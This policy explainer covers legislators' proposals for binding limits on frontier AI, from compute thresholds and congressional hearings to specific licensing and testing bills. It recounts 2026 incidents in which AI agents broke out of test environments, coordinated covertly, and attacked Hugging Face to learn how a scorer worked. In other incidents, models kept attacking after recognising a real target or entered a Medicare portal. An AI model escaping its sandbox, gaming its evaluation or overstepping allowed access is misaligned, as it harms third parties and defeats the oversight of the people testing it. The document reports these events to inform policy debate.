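# Legislators and former officials who back binding limits on frontier AI development

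## What counts as a binding limit, and who has the power to impose one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies build them, and the best known (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are American. Some of these companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks. Since 2023 a growing number of politicians and former officials have argued that the law should restrict this work. They include members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, retired generals, former security officials, and former presidents and prime ministers. They support measures ranging from a duty to report accidents to prison terms for anyone who builds a superintelligent system.

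A binding limit is a legal rule, backed by penalties, that restricts whether or how a company may develop or deploy a frontier system. A company's promise to stop at some level of danger does not count, because the company can rewrite it, and neither does cooperation that a company may withhold. For example, Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they alone decided whether to tell anyone about a break-in by one of their AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own). Both companies said they would welcome a law on the matter.

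### The scale of limits

Most proposals fall somewhere on a scale of seven steps, which run here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. A disclosure duty obliges a developer to tell the government or the public something and otherwise leaves it alone. The Australian government plans to make companies notify it rapidly when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).
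2. An evaluation mandate obliges a developer to submit a system to government or independent testing. The regulator that Australia plans would run independent evaluations of models, Reuters reported.
3. Licensing obliges a developer to obtain government approval before it builds or releases a system, much as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing for advanced AI in 2023.
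4. An emergency suspension power lets an official order a developer to halt or restrict a model. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, proposed such a power for a British minister in 2026.
5. A compute cap forbids anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A law against any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations would be one.
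6. A temporary pause stops work on advanced systems until some condition holds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would pause development until a new federal agency is operating and has set safety rules, as MeriTalk (2026) summarised it.
7. A permanent ban forbids superintelligence outright. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill (one that a member who is not a minister introduces), would prohibit developing, deploying or operating it.

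Under the definition above, a disclosure duty is not a binding limit, since a company that reports everything has complied and can continue development. It still belongs on the scale because stronger rules depend on disclosure. An official who does not know that a model has broken out of its test environment cannot order anyone to switch it off.

Whether an evaluation mandate counts as a binding limit depends less on the test than on what happens when a model fails it. A mandate with no consequence for failure is a more expensive form of disclosure, while one that blocks release after a failed test is effectively a licensing requirement. Two bills that both require "independent testing" can therefore differ greatly.

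The order is also only approximate. A compute cap far above what companies plan to use would restrict nobody, and a licensing agency that refused every application would amount to a ban. Emergency suspension is hard to rank. It looks weaker than licensing because companies can build and release models until an official objects, but it also applies to models already in use, and an official could exercise it within hours.

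Amendments proposed in the House of Lords to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres that pose a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The UK government has rejected the idea, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026). The Cabinet Office argued that the country cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is a good objection to any claim that Britain could stop frontier development by itself, but a weaker one to the amendments, which concern emergencies involving a particular system or data centre. Under them, a minister could order a data centre in Britain to shut down wherever the model it runs was developed.

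### Compute thresholds

A law about frontier models has to identify them, preferably before they are trained. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training, but the company knows roughly how much computation it plans to buy. Computation is also a fair guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points to the link between the computation that goes into a model and its benchmark scores. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

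The figure that comes up most often in American debate is 10^26 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of the chips that leading developers used in 2023 and 2024, would need nearly 3,200 years to reach it. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need eleven and a half days. Chips in a real training run do not sustain their peak rate, and at a third of it the cluster would take about five weeks. A run of that size needs a very large building and a great deal of electricity and money. This is part of the figure's appeal to a regulator, because few organisations can attempt such a run and those that do are hard to miss.

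The European Union's AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The United States used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew a few months later. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. Those figures are above the European threshold but only about a sixth and a third of the American one. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, at several times 10^26.

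These numbers are uncertain because developers seldom publish them. Epoch marks both Claude figures as low-precision because it inferred them from the models' benchmark scores. Such estimates are good enough for research but not for prosecution, so a law with a compute threshold must also require developers to report the compute they use.

Fixed thresholds also become less useful over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that once covered only a few companies' best models would then cover many more, and regulators would have to cope with the numbers or, as Epoch notes, raise the threshold over time. Meanwhile, as training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a dangerous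 model may fall below the threshold. This is a nuisance for a reporting rule but a serious defect in a compute cap, because the cap is meant to limit ability.

### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the case for binding limits rested mainly on arguments about what future systems might do. In July, supporters gained an actual example. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that led the effort, found a previously unknown flaw in a software tool, got out of the environment, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

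*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack and how it came to light. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it published its first account a day later (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

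OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on a board improvised from a file-sharing system, and about 700 of these later joined the attack. The two organisations also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and not, as the common story has it, to steal the answers. By then the agents could already produce an answer to any problem, but they had no way to get the scorer to accept it as legitimately earned.

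OpenAI limited the outside review to the week of 7 to 13 July, so the only account of the earlier months is the company's own. According to that account, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff looked into the alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. No official took part in that decision or knew that one was needed. In the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office used its existing powers to send OpenAI a subpoena.

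OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data and continued after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

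Anthropic regards all this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and notes that its models went through an existing opening, whereas OpenAI's broke through a barrier. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic has the most to gain from it and drew it before METR's independent review. The distinction would have been little comfort to the victims. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, and learned of them only because Anthropic had looked for them. Meta then acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar testing mistake, MeriTalk reported.

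OpenAI's earliest known break-in to a government system was the last to be made public. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of the agency responsible for Medicare, where staff found the message a day later. Word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, more than three months after the break-in. OpenAI apologised and said it had found no evidence of access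 to patient records. It is unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law.

All of these break-ins happened during testing or other internal work, so a rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not have covered any of them. An evaluation mandate would require more of the kind of testing during which the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta incidents occurred, so it would need security rules for the tests themselves. The security standards in Albanese's proposal would cover this testing, along with every other stage of a model's development and deployment.

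### Who can impose a limit

Albanese can act on his proposal because, as leader of the governing party, he can have officials draft legislation, put it on the parliamentary timetable and ask a majority to vote for it. On 10 November he announced a regulator with the power to impose financial penalties, and his ministers plan to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. The rules would apply only to companies that want to operate in Australia, so they could set conditions for entering that market but could not stop a training run elsewhere, such as in Texas.

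In the United States, the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader largely control which bills reach a vote, and the president can veto what passes, though two-thirds of each chamber can override him. Global News reported that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI". The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, and so of the legislative timetable, from January 2027, but Trump still holds the veto.

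Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, can draft, sign, speak, question witnesses and recruit colleagues, but they cannot make either chamber vote. Belonging to the governing party does not by itself give a legislator that power. Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, is a Labour MP under a Labour government, but he is not a minister and does not control the parliamentary timetable. Because a single member can introduce a bill, a long list of bills is a much better measure of opinion in a legislature than of the chance that a law will pass.

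A retired general or a former president cannot introduce a bill or vote on one. They can sign letters, write articles and call old colleagues, and their national security experience can give a cause some credibility when opponents call a limit naive about China. They also don't have to worry about reelection. But their support has legal effect only if it persuades someone in office to act. Committee hearings are one of the few formal settings in Washington where they can address members of Congress, and the committee's chair largely decides who testifies.

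## Congressional hearings on licensing, pausing and limiting AI, 2023 to 2026

At a congressional hearing, members of a committee question witnesses. Committees can subpoena witnesses and put them under oath, but they cannot change the law or advance a bill at a hearing. To advance a bill, a committee holds a markup, a separate meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House or Senate. Between May 2023 and December 2026, witnesses and members endorsed licensing, mandatory testing, shutdown powers and company liability at hearings. There is no public sign that any committee held a markup on a bill to license, pause or ban frontier development.

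### The licensing hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry's claims. All three testified under oath.

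In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above some threshold of capability (transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Because he included development, a company could have needed permission before training a model, not only before releasing it.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, followed up on the suggestion with yes-or-no questions. He said that nuclear power plants need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too and whether there should be an agency to issue it. Altman said yes to both. He also agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to revoke a licence and so put a company out of business. Marcus wanted an agency as well. Montgomery did not, but when pressed, she conceded that some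 tools might need a licence.

IBM instead proposed regulating particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that existing agencies lacked the money and legal powers to do this, and Montgomery agreed. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said rules about uses would be hard to apply because the same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud. These were good objections, and they apply more strongly to frontier models, whose developers sell one system for thousands of purposes.

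John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone, and that Congress might make things worse by regulating what it did not understand. He then asked what two or three reforms they would make. Altman wanted an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency able to recall products and more money for safety research. Kennedy said he was not sure he agreed with the review but called it "a good one".

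Hirono was the most sceptical about licensing. She could not picture a scheme that would cover something so vast, and when Altman suggested labelling AI-generated images, she said that this did not require a licensing agency. Altman replied that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do in 2023. He thought reaching that point might take a long time. This made his proposal easier to support, but a senator who agreed with it could still conclude that there was nothing to do yet.

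The hearing also covered the proposed six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which thousands of people, including Marcus, had called for in an open letter two months earlier. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He was describing the company's existing schedule, so keeping to it would have required no sacrifice.

Many of the senators' questions were about elections, songwriters, local newspapers and jobs rather than limits on frontier models. Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Marcus, rather than a senator, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then answered that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world",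 without saying how.

Senators got few promises. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman to commit to not training models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. He said that creators should have control and that OpenAI was talking to them, but he did not commit. Four senators later sent him written questions, a standard way to follow up after seven-minute turns. The committee printed his replies, along with letters and reports from outside groups, in a volume of more than 1,400 pages.

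Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. He had also said that the Senate's founders designed it to slow things down. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, gave the most prominence to elections and company liability and did not mention licensing in its headline. By September, however, Hawley and Blumenthal had included licensing in a joint proposal.

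### The scientists' hearing and the closed forums

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 and heard from witnesses who went further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. He proposed what was in effect a licensing system, in which new models would have to pass safety tests, some of them run by outside experts and government national security staff, before companies could release them.

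Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, asked for licences, audits and restrictions on systems that pose unacceptable risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and wanted systems that broke the rules taken off the market. The condition about breaking into other computers fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face three years later. Russell has not softened his position since, and in December 2026 he compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

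Congress came closest to a hearing on a specific licensing proposal on 12 September 2023, a few days after Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published theirs. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, welcomed the proposal. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. The senators had published only an outline, not bill text, so witnesses could endorse or reject the idea without addressing details such as which models it would cover.

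The Senate AI Working Group, a small bipartisan group that included the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, educated other senators about AI out of public view. In the summer of 2023 it held three briefings, including the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. That autumn it held nine "Insight Forums" with outside experts. The group then published a roadmap of issues for committees to consider and left the drafting of legislation to them.

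### How industry testimony changed

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again in the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, appeared alongside Altman. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

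The question was loaded, because a witness could reject heavy-handed approval for AI in general and still want a licence for the few most powerful models, which is roughly what Altman proposed in 2023. He had also said then that licensing was meant for future systems. In 2025 he could have argued that those systems had not arrived, but they were two years closer, so his own reasoning should have made licensing more urgent. An oath did not prevent him from changing his position, since it makes a knowingly false statement a crime but does not oblige a witness to hold the same opinion two years later.

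Politics and business probably explain more of the change than any new evidence about safety. In 2023 the subcommittee's chair wanted rules, OpenAI had a clear lead, and critics suspected that licensing would mainly burden its smaller rivals. In 2025 the Commerce Committee's chair wanted fewer rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that alarmed American investors. According to thezvi's running commentary, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the participants hardly mentioned catastrophic risk and spent most of the hearing discussing whether to block AI regulation. Thezvi strongly favours safety rules and was an unsympathetic observer. Still, senators from both parties had spent much of the 2023 hearing asking how to regulate AI, and two years later the main argument was about whether to regulate it.

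The industry was never united on licensing. In 2023 OpenAI's Altman asked for a new agency, while IBM's Montgomery opposed one. In 2025 OpenAI was moving towards the position IBM had held all along.

OpenAI changed its position again after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do. According to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), the company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. This is more than OpenAI wanted in 2025 but less than it wanted in 2023, since the list does not include a licence that an agency could refuse or withdraw. Lehane made the request in a blog post rather than at a hearing, where senators could have asked him about the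 difference.

### Loss of control before the China committee

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates competition with China, and its hearing on 25 June 2025 was about why the United States must lead in AI. Members of both parties also asked the witnesses, who included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or shut down. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether such a failure in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

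These questions weaken the common assumption that anyone who takes competition with China seriously must oppose limits at home. In 2023 Graham had told Altman that no international body would get AI right unless it dealt with China. Tokuda pointed out that a loss of control in California would also be a problem for Beijing, and vice versa. But members raised the danger without agreeing on a limit, and most still wanted the United States to stay ahead. In September 2026 Ro Khanna of California, the committee's next senior Democrat, went further and called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

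### Hearings and briefings in 2026

Before the summer, members of Congress had many worries about AI, and control of frontier models was only one of them. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, warned about advanced chips reaching China and about taxpayers paying for the collapse of debt-financed AI projects. In a statement on the committee's website (2026), she said Congress could "no longer be a bystander". An account on the website of Representative Min's office describes a quiet gathering of House members whose concerns ranged from federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots to AI-generated pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force, and a law to address that concern would look very different from a pause.

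Hawley acted first after the Hugging Face attack. He was by then chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, and he wrote to Altman on 9 September. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its account and had been reckless to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. He asked 16 questions and demanded documents on the company's policies and procedures by 1 October. A company faces no penalty for ignoring a chair's letter, but it risks a subpoena.

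Sanders, a Vermont independent, was in the minority and had no committee of his own to convene, so he arranged a private briefing, held on 16 September and first reported by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The briefing was planned to last one hour (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

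Hinton told members that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". The one-year estimate was his expert judgement, not a calculation, and he based it partly on how far other researchers had shortened their forecasts of superintelligence, from decades to a few years. Nobody could test it in public, because the briefing was closed and produced no sworn testimony or transcript. Privacy may have helped members ask basic questions without embarrassment, but voters could not see who asked them.

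At the officially bipartisan briefing, Hinton proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that this might hold back innovation, according to the automatic summary accompanying Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Sanders said afterwards that he sensed growing urgency among his colleagues. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had already introduced a bill to require shutdown mechanisms, said that people should control AI and not the other way round, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Sanders and Lieu had both held these views before the briefing.

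A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They had announced their plan on 3 September, before Hinton's briefing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House had only the week of the briefing to act before it broke for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

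The most direct public examination of the incidents was a 30 September hearing of Hawley's subcommittee, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". According to Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had studied the attack, told senators that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them closely. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Painter asked the government and the companies to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators supported him.

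Hawley had endorsed licensing in 2023, but at this hearing he repeatedly called for liability. He argued that AI companies should pay when their faulty products hurt people, as other manufacturers do. His rule would give Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI, and the prospect of large claims might make a company more careful. But a company that expects to profit from a dangerous training run could still go ahead and pay for the damage later, and no payment would make up for a catastrophe of the kind Hinton fears. Liability is therefore not a substitute for a power to refuse or halt a project.

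The day before the hearing, the heads of several AI companies had signed a safety accord with Donald Trump, who called it "morally binding". Blumenthal was unimpressed because a company could decide it was no longer morally bound. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure and urged Congress to move faster on AI controls. The senators ended the hearing without agreeing on a next step. Hawley's deadline for OpenAI's documents was the following day, so they could not count on having the company's full answers during the hearing.

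### Subpoenas and the next Congress

The New York City Council cannot license frontier models, but on 5 October it heard sworn testimony from four large AI companies about catastrophic risk. Meta volunteered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Menin asked how likely a cataclysm was and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify it. She also found their answers on legal liability indirect.

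The former employees were blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control on the current path. When Menin asked how to weigh limits against the race with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, replied that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might be a more dangerous adversary than China. His answer depends on his estimate of that risk, which other experts dispute. But it addresses the China argument directly, and a public hearing is a good place to find out whether supporters of that argument have a reply.

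A subpoena can compel a company to appear, but it can't make the company's witness informative or make members agree. In September, senators were negotiating a narrower bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The lead negotiators were Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican majority leader John Thune, and Cruz, who had asked Altman about the harm of prior approval the year before. People who spoke to Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and expected it within days. In early December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

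Democrats will choose the subjects and witnesses for congressional hearings from January 2027, and they have promised many hearings. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has joked about how many subpoenas the party will issue. The December hearings on Nvidia's chief executive and chip exports suggest that much of this work may not concern limits on AI development.

It is also unclear which committee will handle AI legislation. The Banking, Commerce, Judiciary and Homeland Security committees have all held hearings on parts of the subject, but a committee can usually mark up only bills in its own field. Hawley could hold a hearing on liability in a disaster-management subcommittee, but a liability bill would normally go to Judiciary or Commerce. A single committee on AI would reduce this problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries,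 the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, and that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system goes wrong, but as an informal group the caucus has no subpoena power and cannot send a bill to the floor.

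## Hawley and Blumenthal's proposals for licensing and mandatory evaluation

Hawley and Blumenthal led the May 2023 hearing on licensing and later wrote two proposals. Their September 2023 outline would have required developers of advanced models to hold a licence. Their September 2025 bill would require developers to submit models for government testing but would not let the government reject a model. The Senate has not voted on the bill.

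### The 2023 framework

The two senators announced their outline on 8 September 2023, and the online archive AGORA keeps a copy titled *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). A company would have to register with an independent oversight body if it developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, it would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to keep the industry from capturing its regulator.

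The senators' outline based licences on how a company ran itself and set no standard that a model had to meet. In that respect, the senators asked for less than Altman had in May. The rest of the outline covered lawsuits, export controls, disclosure, and protections for consumers and children. It would have let people sue AI companies for harm and denied those companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

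Blumenthal called the framework a "milestone" and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would first have to define the key elements of a licensing system. The senators took two years to produce a bill that did not include a licence.

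### What the 2025 bill would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that amount, so the bill would not cover the model the senators had named as their example two years earlier.

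The definition of a developer is broader, covering anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system, or who takes steps to start training one. A start-up that downloaded a very large open model and reworked it would have the same duties as the company that built it.

Every covered developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, give the energy secretary the system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), along with detailed information about its design and training. The bill also lists the "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

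No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deployment means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing an open model. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would run classified evaluations and try to get past a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. They would look for dangers including loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge of the system). The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it covers both the Hugging Face attack and a chatbot that ignores an instruction. It also lists serious harm to civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets" among the dangers. Congress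 can reasonably worry about these, but a red team cannot determine in a laboratory how many jobs a model will eliminate.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, along with proposed ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

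The bill therefore keeps licensing only as something the department must recommend. If a president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the plan would be due on 24 February 2028, and Congress would then have to pass another law to carry it out.

### A developer with a covered model

Suppose the programme is running and a company begins a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, working at a third of its peak rate, the run takes 104 days and passes the threshold on day 35. The company's duties begin well before release, but it is unclear exactly when. The department could point out that a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The company could answer that a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so none exists before day 35.

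Suppose the department asks on day 110 for the weights, the code and the training data, all by day 120. The company supplies everything but the training data, which it considers a trade secret, and releases the model on day 150. By the time it hands over the data on day 240, it has been in breach for 120 days and owes at least $120 million, or $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in a little over two days, but the same daily minimum could bankrupt a start-up that had only modified someone else's model. The bill does not specify who would set the fine or how far above the minimum it should go.

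If a company hands over everything on time and testers find the model trying to copy itself to outside servers and hiding the attempt, the department must give the company a formal report identifying the risks. The company can still release the model immediately, because the ban on deployment depends on cooperation with the programme, not on the test results. By the test set out earlier, the bill therefore sets a binding limit only on companies that do not cooperate, while the rest face an expensive disclosure duty.

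The bill has an advantage over rules that apply only at release: the duty to cooperate falls on the developer, so the department could ask to test a model that the company uses only internally. The unreleased OpenAI research model that led the Hugging Face attack would have been covered if its training had crossed the threshold, though officials could not have ordered the company to stop running it.

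### The Romney group's proposals

Four other senators had already proposed giving officials the power to refuse a model. In April 2024 Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework in a letter (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required developers to notify the government before training and obtain a licence before release. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model could be open to everyone and a riskier one only to vetted customers. In December the group and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which replaced the licence with a review. Developers would run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results. The office would have up to 90 days to review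 the model and could prohibit its deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum civil fine was $1 million a day, which Hawley and Blumenthal later used as a minimum.

The Romney group tried to reassure industry about its bill. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Hassan, describes the evaluation as a "take-home test" and promises a "presumption of approval". The review would also cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how people could lose control of AI, had objected to this narrow focus in *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), arguing that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in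 the hands of well-meaning users. The office proposed by the Romney group could have stopped a model that helped people make a biological weapon but could not have required a test for scheming, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would test for scheming but could not stop the model.

The Romney bill expired in January 2025, two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended and Romney retired from the Senate.

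### Arguments over evaluation and licensing

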